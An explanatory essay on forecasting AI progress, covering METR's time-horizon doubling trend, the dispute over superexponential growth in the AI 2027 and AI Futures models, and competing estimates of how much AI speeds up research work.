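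Most analysts accept that the pace increased, but they disagree about what that means for later years. In August 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, that the doubling time had been about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. One explanation for the acceleration is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It works best where a computer can check the answer, and Epoch AI found that the measures showing an acceleration were concentrated in programming and mathematics. If companies sped up progress by shifting computation to this kind of training, the gain should fade once the training takes up a large share of their spending. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of version 1.1, forecast such a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, although its median for human-level AI was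 still only three years away.

The other possibility is that the doubling time will keep falling.

### Two curves that start out alike

Suppose that the first doubling takes six months. On one curve every later doubling also takes six months. On the other, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so the second takes 5.4 months and the third 4.86. The time needed for n doublings on the accelerating curve is

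6 + 6 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.9² + … = 60 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

However large n becomes, the total never passes 60 months.

| Doublings | Growth in the horizon | Every doubling takes 6 months | Each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8-fold | 18 months | 16.3 months |
| 5 | 32-fold | 30 months | 24.6 months |
| 10 | about 1,000-fold | 60 months | 39.1 months |
| 20 | about a million-fold | 120 months | 52.7 months |
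| no limit | infinite | never | 60 months |

After three doublings the curves are less than two months apart. Eighteen months in, the accelerating curve gives a horizon about 30% longer than the steady one. That gap is small compared with the uncertainty in METR's estimate for Opus 4.5, whose interval ran from 170 to 729 minutes, roughly from half the central estimate to more than twice it. Plotting many models helps because independent errors partly cancel, but errors in the tasks or the human timings affect all the models together. An analyst who did not know the first doubling time could also fit the early part of the accelerating curve with a steady doubling time of 5.4 months. That line would take 54 months to reach ten doublings, while the accelerating curve would take 39.

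METR also tried fitting other curves. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date). METR rejected an S-shaped curve because it had seen no sign of a slowdown, and without a slowdown, small changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

The longer record is also evidence against the doubling time having shrunk by a steady 10% per doubling since 2019. At Greenblatt's historical rate, the time horizon would have doubled nearly nine times in the five years to 2024. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the one before, the doubling time would have fallen from about 300 days to about 120 by 2024, but Greenblatt put it at 185 that year. It then fell to 135 days over the following year, slightly more than a 10% reduction per doubling would produce.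 The data are therefore compatible with an acceleration that began recently, and with a single jump in speed followed by steady growth.

Those who expect acceleration argue mostly that a ten-year project requires few abilities that a one-year project does not, because both depend on planning, noticing mistakes and recovering from them. An AI that recovered from every mistake could keep going indefinitely, so its horizon would have no limit. At some point, each doubling should therefore become easier than the last. Lifland found this argument much more convincing at long horizons than at short ones. Going from 100 years to 1,000 years seemed likely to be much easier than going from one day to ten days, but Lifland was less sure that going from one week to ten weeks would be.

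### The AI 2027 model and titotal's criticism

Lifland and Jurkovic's timelines model for *AI 2027* quantifies this argument. Lifland gave superexponential growth a 45% probability. If only the shape of the curve were uncertain, and everything else were fixed at Lifland's central estimates, the median date would jump from 2031 to 2028 as that probability passed 50%. The full simulation also varies the other inputs, so the median shifts gradually instead, but it still depends heavily on a probability that nobody can read off the graph.

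In 2025 a critic writing as titotal published a long analysis of the model, objecting that the accelerating curve had no empirical support, that its formula was arbitrary, and that the forecast depended on the curve's form where readers would expect it to depend on the data. The model's arithmetic bears out the last point. Suppose METR had been badly wrong and the starting horizon was 0.9 seconds instead of 15 minutes, a thousand times shorter. With steady doublings every 4.5 months, the milestone would move 45 months later. On the accelerating curve, with Jurkovic's requirement, it would move only about 10 months later.

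Titotal also asked what would happen in the world as the curve steepened. With the model's median settings, AI's horizon would grow from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks. Computing power, data and staff would hardly change in that time, and the model counted AI's help with research separately. A person facing a project of that size would study, find mentors and learn on the job. The nearest equivalent for an AI is more training or a new design, which takes longer than five weeks. Titotal suspected that the model counted some of the same acceleration twice.

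Lifland, replying for Kokotajlo as well, conceded that the choice of accelerating function was "fairly arbitrary" and that the model should ideally have included uncertainty about it. Lifland also dropped one of the arguments for acceleration, agreed that a graph the team had shared did not closely match a typical run of the model, and paid titotal a $500 reward. But Lifland found titotal's alternative curve less plausible than the original, and defended using judgement where data were missing, arguing that a model limited to well-measured quantities would leave out some of the most relevant ones. A forecaster who accepted the rest of the model but was very confident that growth was not inherently superexponential would still give superhuman coders more than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

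Titotal was right that the data did not determine the curve, and Lifland largely accepts this in his reply. A straight line on METR's plot fits the past well, but extending it through another eight or ten doublings also assumes a shape for the curve, so steady growth is not a neutral choice. A forecaster who rules out acceleration is in effect giving zero probability to something Lifland considered 45% likely.

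### The same trend moves people in opposite directions

New measurements did not settle the matter. When METR published GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter in tdo's thread called it strong evidence against the superexponential line on an *AI 2027* graph, which reached four hours by the end of 2025. The result counted against a steep version of that curve starting in early 2025, but it was much less informative about a gentler or later acceleration.

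In a separate comment on the trend, Lifland wrote that how people should update "just depends on your prior views". He said Kokotajlo, who had given about a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2027, should lower that estimate a bit, and someone at 10% or less should probably raise theirs. Lifland himself, at 20–25%, would stay about the same.

Under the ordinary rules of probability, the same measurement can move two forecasters in opposite directions. Suppose horizons follow either a slow curve with seven-month doublings, a middle curve with four-month doublings or an accelerating curve. The chance of human-level AI by 2027 is zero on the slow curve, 20% on the middle one and 80% on the accelerating one. One forecaster gives the curves weights of 10%, 40% and 50%, for an overall chance of 48%. Another gives them 60%, 35% and 5%, for an overall chance of 11%. Now METR measures a doubling time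 of four months, and both forecasters agree that this result is twice as likely on the middle curve as on either of the others. The first forecaster's estimate falls to 40%, and the second's rises to 13%.

In this example the evidence brings the two forecasters closer together, whereas the staged scenario of 2023 did not bring Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil closer until its final stages. But the convergence is slow, and the two forecasters are still a factor of three apart. A second measurement of the same trend would add less than the first because it would share many of the same errors.

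### How far the yardstick stretches

All of these calculations treat every doubling of the horizon as the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans, instead of assuming a straight line. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 minutes and 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

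GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, had a horizon of about five or six minutes on the version 1.1 tasks, and Opus 4.5 passed five hours the next year. Part of that climb crossed the easy stretch, so some of the apparent recent acceleration may come from the tasks rather than from faster progress in AI. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) argues more generally that no measure of AI ability has equal-sized units like degrees Celsius. If so, whether progress looks exponential or faster than exponential depends partly on what the analyst plots.

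Errors in the human timings affect the trend less than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to include people's failed attempts and the uncertainty that comes from timing only a few people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. At 131 days per doubling, a factor of 2.3 shifts a forecast by about five months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, its timings understate the length of the long tasks, and horizons have been growing faster than its graph shows.

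Changing the type of task has a much larger effect. Greenblatt's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, 2026) considers software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, such as writing a drop-in replacement for an existing program. Greenblatt had expected the 50% horizon on these tasks to be four times longer than on METR's set, but it seemed to be about 20 times longer, and Greenblatt thought a factor well above 100 was plausible. A factor of 20 is more than four doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at 131 days per doubling.

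Greenblatt thinks this is because an AI can write its own tests for such tasks and keep changing the program until it passes them, so mistakes only slow it down. In two trials on projects that would take a person an estimated 3 to 30 years, a system Greenblatt had built completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor. On a research task that required improving something already well optimised, the AI made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress.

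Greenblatt concluded that horizons on these easily checked tasks were already growing superexponentially, and raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. This is the most direct evidence for the accelerating curve, but it rests on one researcher's trials, demonstrations by others and rough estimates of how long people would have taken. It also comes from the kind of work AI does best. Greenblatt thought that only a small part of current AI research was work of this kind, and that AI's judgement was improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks.

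Horizons appear to be shorter on everyday work inside AI companies than on METR's tasks. Greenblatt put the difference at a factor of two or three and saw no sign that it was growing quickly. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found a much larger and widening gap in data released by OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times those OpenAI reported for its internal work and 41 times Google's.

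The comparison has weaknesses. Naam did not use METR's own measurements of these models but inferred their horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score computed from many benchmarks. Real workloads may also include tasks that nobody could complete, which would make an 80% success rate much harder to reach. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, a model would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Still, METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check scores it. It also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A forecaster therefore has to decide which horizon matters for the milestone before extending any curve.

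### When the models outgrow the tasks

By early 2026 the best models succeeded at nearly every task in METR's set, so the test was saturated. With few failures, there is little data for fitting the point on the curve where success drops to 50%, and the result depends heavily on a handful of long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the other 26.

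The error bars grew accordingly. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Planned Obsolescence reported a central estimate of about 12 hours and a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than three and a half doublings above the bottom, or about 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. Small decisions in the analysis also began to matter. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake in its statistical model had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. In May, it added a notice to its graph that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

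METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relayed The Information's report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

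A working week is about 40 hours. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025, a year of growth would give about 19 hours if the time horizon doubled every 196 days, 37 hours if it doubled every 131 days and 92 hours if it doubled every 89 days. The new result is closest to the middle figure, although the change of tasks makes the comparison rough. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, lies between the two shorter doubling times in version 1.1. The result shows no sign of a slowdown or of a doubling time that keeps shrinking.

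Models did much worse on the tasks that called for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing good tests is part of AI research, so forecasters need to know how quickly this kind of judgement is improving to predict when that research will be automated. The doubling time on checkable tasks does not measure that improvement.

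## The AI Futures Model: two colleagues, one model, different numbers

Lifland and Kokotajlo work at the same organisation, study the same measurements and helped build the same forecasting model, the AI Futures Model. In April 2026 their median dates for automated coding were still two years apart. Anyone can run the model on a public website and change its parameters. When a reader asked why their dates differed, Lifland could replace Kokotajlo's numbers with his own, one at a time, and see how far each change moved the date.

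### From automated coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project released the model in December 2025. The model's main inputs are a leading AI company's computing power and research staff. It uses these to calculate how quickly research makes AI software more efficient, and therefore how quickly effective compute grows.

The earliest milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which the company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Some readers found this definition ambiguous because no company will really face that choice. The modellers date the milestone by guessing what time horizon such a system would need at 80% success, then extending METR's trend to that point. They plot the trend against effective compute instead of calendar time because they do not expect the inputs to keep growing at today's rates. In the AXRP podcast interview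 *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that companies could not keep expanding their computing power and staff this fast for many more years unless AI had automated a good deal of work by then. AI's help with research, however, speeds progress up.

Faster coding eventually stops helping much, because experiments also need computing power. Lifland recalled that in the model even unlimited coding labour speeds up research only about 15-fold. The next stage therefore concerns research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. An AI that automates coding and matches the best human researcher's taste is a Superhuman AI Researcher, and the company no longer needs human researchers.

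From there AI improves itself, and the model's output depends on two quantities. Each tenfold gain in software efficiency improves research taste by m powers of ten. Each further tenfold gain requires β powers of ten more accumulated research. If better taste were the only thing speeding up research, each doubling of AI's research speed would take this many times as long as the one before:

ratio = 2^(β/m − 1)

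When m is larger than β, the ratio β/m is below one and progress keeps accelerating even without new chips. Lifland's median values in December gave β/m = 0.315/0.248, so each doubling would take about 20% longer than the last. The ratio was below one in 38% of simulations. The final milestone, superintelligence, requires AI to exceed the best humans by twice the margin by which the best humans exceed the median professional. AI can still reach it in the model when the ratio is above one, because the company also keeps adding computing power.

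The project says that only some of the model's values come from data and calls the rest "intuitive guesses", but the model's structure matters at least as much as those guesses. With Lifland's median values, the older *AI 2027* model put the superhuman coder in January 2027, assuming superexponential growth, and the new one put it in December 2031. About two of those five years came from expecting less help from AI before coding is fully automated. Slower growth in computing power and staff, the computing needs of experiments, and revised parameter values added about a year each. Kokotajlo and Lifland both accepted the new structure, so the gap between their forecasts doesn't reflect this shift. Forecasters who share a model can easily seem to agree more than the uncertainty about the model warrants.

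### Replacing Kokotajlo's numbers with Lifland's

Lifland posted the result of the exercise on the AI Futures Project's blog. Each date comes from a single run with every parameter at its median value.

| Parameter values | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's | June 2028 |
| Kokotajlo's, with a doubling time of 4.5 months instead of 4 | October 2028 |
| The same, with a required time horizon of 125 working years instead of 1 | December 2029 |
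| Lifland's | November 2029 |

The two colleagues' forecasts differ almost entirely because they set two of the model's 33 parameters differently. Their other differences together shift the forecast by a month.

The doubling time is the less troublesome of the two. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that both men had used 5.5 months and shortened it in early 2026, after METR published a new version of its measurements and the latest models stayed on the fast recent trend. Lifland thought Kokotajlo gave slightly less weight to the chance that progress would slow back towards the older trend. Simple arithmetic predicts the effect of their different doubling times fairly well. June 2028 was 26 months away, and a doubling time one-eighth longer extends that to 29 months, while the model gives 30.

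### One working year or 125

Lifland offered three reasons for the much larger disagreement over the required horizon, though he was describing Kokotajlo's reasoning as he understood it.

Kokotajlo sets a lower standard of reliability for an Automated Coder than Lifland does. An AI that fails at a third of its long tasks might still replace a company's engineers if it can cheaply try again. Under the lower standard, an AI needs a shorter time horizon at 80% success to qualify.

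He also thinks the tasks are shorter, partly because the two men count time differently when many people work in parallel. If 50 engineers finish a project in two and a half years, adding up their time gives 125 years of work. Someone who splits the project into the pieces each engineer handled might never find a task longer than a few months. Some of the 125-fold gap may come from this difference in counting, and the two could remove that part by agreeing on a rule, without learning anything new about AI.

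The last reason is a kind of escape velocity. On this view, an AI at first needs only a horizon long enough to improve itself so quickly that it can do each longer task by the time that task comes up. Lifland wrote that he did not feel he fully understood this argument. One difficulty is that the required horizon would then depend on how fast AI is improving, which the model represents with other parameters.

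Kokotajlo lowered his requirement because of Claude Opus 4.6, while Lifland, who also knew about the model, stayed at 125 years. Readers of the AI Futures Project's December post also disagreed about the requirement. One suggested that a one-month horizon might be enough and that ten years would certainly be superhuman, since an engineer with a 40-year career spends perhaps a quarter of it actually engineering. Another pointed out that METR tests AI with fairly basic tools, and that an AI that could build better ones might not need as long a horizon. One of the modellers agreed that this could justify lowering the requirement a little.

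On the podcast, Lifland said that people "disagree wildly" about the level of ability required. The host, Daniel Filan, asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the past data equally well and have time horizons become infinite in 2045 instead of 2027. Lifland called the dependence on intuition "an unavoidable problem currently". He thought it would last until forecasters found a trend for which they could roughly agree on how to extend it and which level counted as the milestone. He considered METR's trend better on both counts than anything before it, but still far from good enough.

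### Why seven more doublings take only 14 months

Going from 1 year to 125 takes almost exactly seven doublings. At 4.5 months per doubling, that would take 31 months, but in the model it takes 14, or two months per doubling.

The main reason is that Kokotajlo and Lifland both expect superexponential growth, and the extra doublings come at the end, when each one is short. Suppose the 80% horizon starts at one hour, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 5% less time than the one before. The horizon reaches a working year of 2,000 hours after eleven doublings, when the doubling time is about 2.6 months. The next seven doublings take about 15 months in total. The real model differs in its details, and AI's growing help with research shortens the late doublings further.

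An assumption that the two men share therefore shrinks the gap between their dates by more than half. If evidence convinced both of them that growth was steady, their dates would move further apart even though they agreed on that point. In December, Kokotajlo tried steady growth with his own values, and his date for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. When he combined steady growth with the recent doubling time of about four months, it moved only to 2030.

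Kokotajlo was not sure that he should have left the other parameters alone. He expects AI to eventually beat people at tasks of every length, which never happens with steady growth. He argued that anyone who assumes steady growth must mean something different by a time horizon, and so might need a different required horizon as well. This is a general weakness of swapping parameters one at a time, because a value that makes sense in one person's set may not make sense in another's. The order of the swaps also matters a little. If Lifland had changed the required horizon first, while the doubling time was still four months, that step would probably have added about 12 months to the forecast instead of 14.

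### The difference outside the model

Both forecasters adjust the model's results to reach their overall forecasts. In April, Kokotajlo's overall median was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030, a gap of roughly 24 months, compared with 17 months in the model runs with median parameters. Lifland guessed that the biggest further difference between them was "pure vibes-level". Kokotajlo felt that progress in coding agents was leading to an Automated Coder in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while Lifland felt it would take longer.

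Each man had a small record of past success to support his feeling, Kokotajlo's that the dates should be earlier than the model's and Lifland's that they should be later. In December, the model's dates were later than Kokotajlo intuitively expected. He mostly went with the model but kept some weight on his intuition because it had served him well over the previous decade. Lifland adds time for flaws that nobody has found yet and for possible shortages of training data. He had done the same with the *AI 2027* model, choosing 2030 for the superhuman coder when the model gave December 2028, and later thought that 2030 looked more accurate.

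They also disagreed about what happens after coding is automated. The most important parameter for that stage is how quickly AI's research taste improves. Kokotajlo's median for it was 3.0 and Lifland's was 2.1. Using Lifland's value in Kokotajlo's forecast increased the time between Automated Coder and superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years. Lifland and colleagues reported in August that Lifland had raised his figure to 2.3 because of a forthcoming evaluation of AI's research taste, while Kokotajlo, whose figure was already higher, hadn't changed his.

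### A measure with a less disputed endpoint

Kokotajlo had wanted to replace the time horizon from the start. In the December post he wondered whether a horizon of one month was enough or whether AI would need one of 100 years. He thought coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work, would be a much better trend to extend if the data existed. In August 2026 he, Lifland and Halstead added coding uplift and company revenue to the model and gave uplift the most weight.

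An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the authors track the part above one. If that part doubles at regular intervals, the wait is

time remaining = log2[(uplift required − 1) / (uplift now − 1)] × doubling time

Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2x, the uplift at the Automated Coder milestone at 20x, and the doubling time of the uplift minus 1 at 5 months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028 when counted from mid-August 2026. The 20x uplift is well above what one might expect of a system that merely replaces engineers, because an AI that can do even the hardest parts of the job will be far better than people at most of the rest.

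The table changes one of Kokotajlo's inputs at a time.

| Input changed | Wait | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 10x required instead of 20x | 16 months | December 2027 |
| 40x required instead of 20x | 26 months | October 2028 |
| Uplift now 4x instead of 2x | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Uplift now 1.2x instead of 2x | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months instead of 5 | 15 months | November 2027 |
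| Doubling time 7.5 months instead of 5 | 32 months | April 2029 |

A fourfold disagreement about the endpoint shifts the forecast by about ten months if the measure is uplift, and by nine months if it is a time horizon that doubles every 4.5 months. The advantage of uplift is that people disagree about its endpoint by a smaller factor. The full AI Futures Model implies an endpoint of 32x in the median case, and the authors expect the true figure to be a little lower. Kokotajlo's range for the time horizon runs from a month to 100 years, a factor of 1,200, or about ten doublings.

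However, the starting point is now much less certain than a measured time horizon. Estimates of current uplift ranged from 1.04x, by METR, to 4x, in a survey of Anthropic's staff. The formula is very sensitive to low values, because the part of the uplift above one is five times larger at 2x than at 1.2x. In the table, moving from 1.2x to 4x brings the date forward by 20 months, about twice the effect of the fourfold change in the endpoint. Uncertainty about the starting point is still better for forecasters than uncertainty about the endpoint, since researchers can run experiments on today's programmers but not on a system that does not exist. But on the podcast, before the change of method, Lifland already worried that uplift was getting hard to measure because people no longer wanted to work without AI.

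The full model handles uplift somewhat differently from the formula. Users enter today's uplift and its doubling time, and the model calculates how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. It also shortens the doubling time as full automation approaches, though its developers say this matters much less for uplift than superexponential growth does for time horizons.

The authors related the leading AI developer's annualised revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points, and scores were rising by about 15 points a year, so revenue was growing about tenfold a year. They assumed growth of only five- to sevenfold a year because they expected it to slow soon. They also guessed how much a company would be earning when it had just automated its coding. Choosing that revenue level takes at least as much judgement as choosing the required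 time horizon.

### Three methods and one forecaster

With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder. This struck him because he had guessed the parameters without working out what they implied, and it made him slightly more confident in the result. In a footnote, the authors say they may have been "subconsciously biased" towards confirming their existing views. They had tried not to look at results while choosing values, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift parameters.

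The agreement is evidence against errors in any one data source. The time horizon comes from METR's tests, the uplift figures mostly from surveys and small studies, and revenue from companies' finances, so a mistake in METR's human timings would not affect the other two. The agreement is weaker evidence against errors in Kokotajlo's judgement, because he chose the endpoint for time horizons and revenue, adjusted the growth rates, and had believed for years that the milestone was close. All three methods also feed into the same model, so if its assumptions about computing power and research are wrong, all three dates will be wrong.

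Kokotajlo estimated an uplift doubling time of about 3.5 months from the Anthropic surveys, but lengthened it to 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who both sensed that it was longer. Deferring to well-informed colleagues is sensible, but it means that if Kokotajlo's and Lifland's estimates had come out close together, their agreement would have been weaker evidence than agreement between two independent judgements.

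Replacing the parameter that had explained most of Kokotajlo and Lifland's disagreement did not reduce it. In August, Kokotajlo's overall median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030, a gap of 26 months, slightly wider than in April. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030, while Lifland did not reach 90% until October 2070. Part of the disagreement had probably moved into the uplift doubling time, and Lifland still added time for unknown flaws in the model. In November, METR's assessment of the pace of progress at Anthropic moved both forecasts earlier, after which Lifland and colleagues all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

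### How much METR's simpler model confirms

Thomas Kwa built METR's eight-parameter model of February 2026 by simplifying the AI Futures Model, so its median of 2032 for automating 99% of AI research is not a fully independent check on the larger model. Kwa drew on earlier timelines models for the parameter values, according to METR's note, and his path for computing power after 2030 approximates the larger model's.

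Besides leaving out time horizons and superexponential growth, Kwa dropped research taste as a separate skill and assumed that AI never automates quite everything. Human researchers work only on what is left, so if AI can do a fraction f of the tasks, then

uplift = 1 / (1 − f)

Automating half the tasks gives a 2x uplift, 95% gives 20x and 99% gives 100x. If f is the fraction of tasks automated, the uplift minus one equals f / (1 − f), the odds form of f. METR's S-shaped curve makes these odds rise as a fixed power of effective compute, so when effective compute grows at a steady rate, the uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's simple formula made exactly this assumption six months later.

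The two can therefore be compared by hand. If effective compute grows thirteenfold a year, METR's range for the steepness of the curve implies a doubling time of about 5 to 14 months, with the middle at about 9. Kokotajlo's 5 months is at the fast end, though the match is not exact because METR's uplift covers all AI research and Kokotajlo's covers only coding. METR assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026. Reaching 99% from there takes 6.6 to 8.2 doublings, which at 9 months each puts the milestone between early 2031 and spring 2032. That is close to METR's own forecast, so the formula captures most of what its simulation does.

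METR's result is good evidence that a date in the early 2030s does not depend on superexponential time horizons, but much weaker evidence that the inputs are right. If two models assume that software efficiency grows fivefold a year, and the true figure is threefold, the hand calculation above comes out 15 to 19 months too early. The other model would also be too early, and the two would still agree.

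Kwa could not test the model against earlier years, because AI had automated very little research before 2025. After trying this and other variations on the AI Futures Model, he concluded that any reasonable timelines model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hit a wall or someone deliberately slowed it. Those variations all share one basic design, so their agreement is weak evidence for a claim about every reasonable model.

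## How much AI speeds up research: one parameter measured several ways

In August 2026, Kokotajlo put current coding uplift at 2x, choosing from estimates that ranged from 1.04x to 4x. By October, some Anthropic staff were reporting 12x. Some of the spread comes from people misjudging their own work, but much of it is because "uplift" can mean several different quantities.

### From one task to a whole company

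METR (2026) distinguishes gains in speed from gains in the value of someone's work, and expects speed to overstate value. For example, a researcher might spend one hour using AI to build a data dashboard that would have taken ten hours by hand. That is a 10x speedup on the task, but the researcher would probably never have built the dashboard without AI, because it was not worth ten hours.

AI usually raises a researcher's total output by less than it speeds up the tasks it does best. If coding takes half of a researcher's week and AI makes it eight times faster, a week's work takes 56% as long, a speedup of about 1.8x.

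Ryan Greenblatt proposed a stricter definition for a whole company in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. A company's "serial labour acceleration", or labour speedup for short, is how many times faster everyone would have to work at everything, including meetings and thinking, for the company to be as productive without AI as it is now. Counting how many times more staff the company would need instead would give a larger number, because adding people helps less than speeding up the people already there.

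The pace of AI progress rises least, because it also depends on computing power. A 10x gain on the dashboard, a 1.8x gain for the researcher and a 1.25x gain in the company's pace of progress could all be correct at once. The pace of the whole field also depends on what other companies do.

### Trials, polls and code

METR has timed developers in randomised trials and surveyed technical workers. Anthropic polled its research staff for *When AI builds itself*. For the November instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the newest AI. Epoch AI estimated how long OpenAI's engineers would have needed to write their code by hand. Except for OpenAI's survey, the results in the table compare working with AI to working without it.

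| Estimate | Sample | Question | Result | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR trial, early 2025 | 16 open-source developers | How long do tasks take with and without AI? | About 20% slower with AI | Too low for today's AI |
| METR trial, late 2025 | Software developers | The same | 1.04x to 1.2x | Too low |
| METR survey, early 2026 | 349 technical workers | How much more valuable is your work, and how much faster? | 1.4x to 2x in value, 3x in speed | Too high |
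| Anthropic poll, March 2026 | 130 research staff | How much more do you produce with Mythos Preview? | 4x | Too high |
| Anthropic polls, October 2026 | Staff who replied on Slack | How much does the latest model speed up your work? | Up to 12x | Too high |
| OpenAI survey, November 2026 | OpenAI researchers | What would you give up to use today's AI instead of GPT-5.2? | 30% of compute or 40% of headcount | Too low for total uplift |
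| Epoch AI, spring 2026 | 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex | How long would this code take by hand? | Over 24 hours' work on 8% of days | Too high |

Only the trials measure the speedup without relying on someone to imagine working without AI. METR randomly chose which of each developer's tasks allowed AI, then compared how long the tasks took. In early 2025, developers were about 20% slower with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. That gap of about 40 percentage points is the best reason to distrust self-reports, although it partly reflects the developers' inexperience with AI tools, and Anthropic's staff are experienced with them.

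The later trial had a selection problem. Participants had to do some tasks without AI, and METR thinks that people who found AI most useful were less willing to sign up. By 2026, according to Kwa (2026), developers preferred using AI so strongly that METR could not run such a trial. The most trustworthy method therefore stops working when uplift becomes large, which is when forecasters most want to measure it.

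To get better self-reports, METR's survey asked about value in three ways. Two of the questions should have produced roughly equivalent answers, but they did not. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two of the value questions. It could see public results for two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The sample is also weak, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

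Anthropic's March poll asked staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview, then its newest model, compared with no AI. The median answer was about 4x, as was the geometric mean, which is the figure forecasters usually cite. Greenblatt complained that outsiders could not tell what Anthropic meant by productivity or how long people had spent answering. He guessed that the labour speedup was about 1.55x, and that well-informed employees who had thought about it would say something closer to 1.5x than 4x. METR (2026) similarly criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, its framing and how finely it divided the answers.

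The 12x figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff answered informal Slack polls by choosing an emoji, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence.

OpenAI asked researchers how much of their team's compute or headcount they would give up to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2, rather than asking for a speedup multiple. The median answer was 30% of compute or 40% of headcount. Karthik Tadepalli, who writes the blog Beyond Imitation, converted these answers into a labour speedup of about 1.3x and, in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), compared it with the much higher figures from Anthropic. But 1.3x is the gain over GPT-5.2, which could already write code, rather than over working without AI. If GPT-5.2 by itself made researchers 1.5 times as fast, the total speedup would be about 2x.

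Epoch AI's method relies on code rather than staff opinions. Three AI models read each change engineers merged into the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to write it without AI. In the third quarter of 2025, the core contributors submitted more than 24 hours' worth of work on 0.7% of the days they submitted code. By the second quarter of 2026, the share was 8.2%. No engineer could do that much by hand in a day, so AI was clearly helping. But without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently, so Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper limit on the time saved. For a typical change, the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest.

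Kwa tried to turn code into an estimate of researchers' output. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If they had spent half their time coding before AI, and AI helped with nothing else, a standard economic model gives

researcher uplift = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Kwa's estimate hardly depends on how well extra code can replace other research work, staying between 2.75x and 2.91x whether it is a poor replacement or a good one. If it is a poor replacement, researchers would shift their time away from coding, so producing eight times as much code would require AI to make coding more than 20 times faster. A speedup that large would free a lot of time for other work. If extra code is a good replacement, researchers would spend more time coding, and a speedup of about fivefold would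 be enough.

The quality of the code matters much more. Developers in METR's early trial seem to have written about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the estimate is very uncertain. Correcting for these extra lines, and for AI helping less with the most important code, lowers the result to 1.8x–2.1x. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa settled on about 2.5x but noted that others at METR disagreed.

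### Converting labour uplift into overall progress

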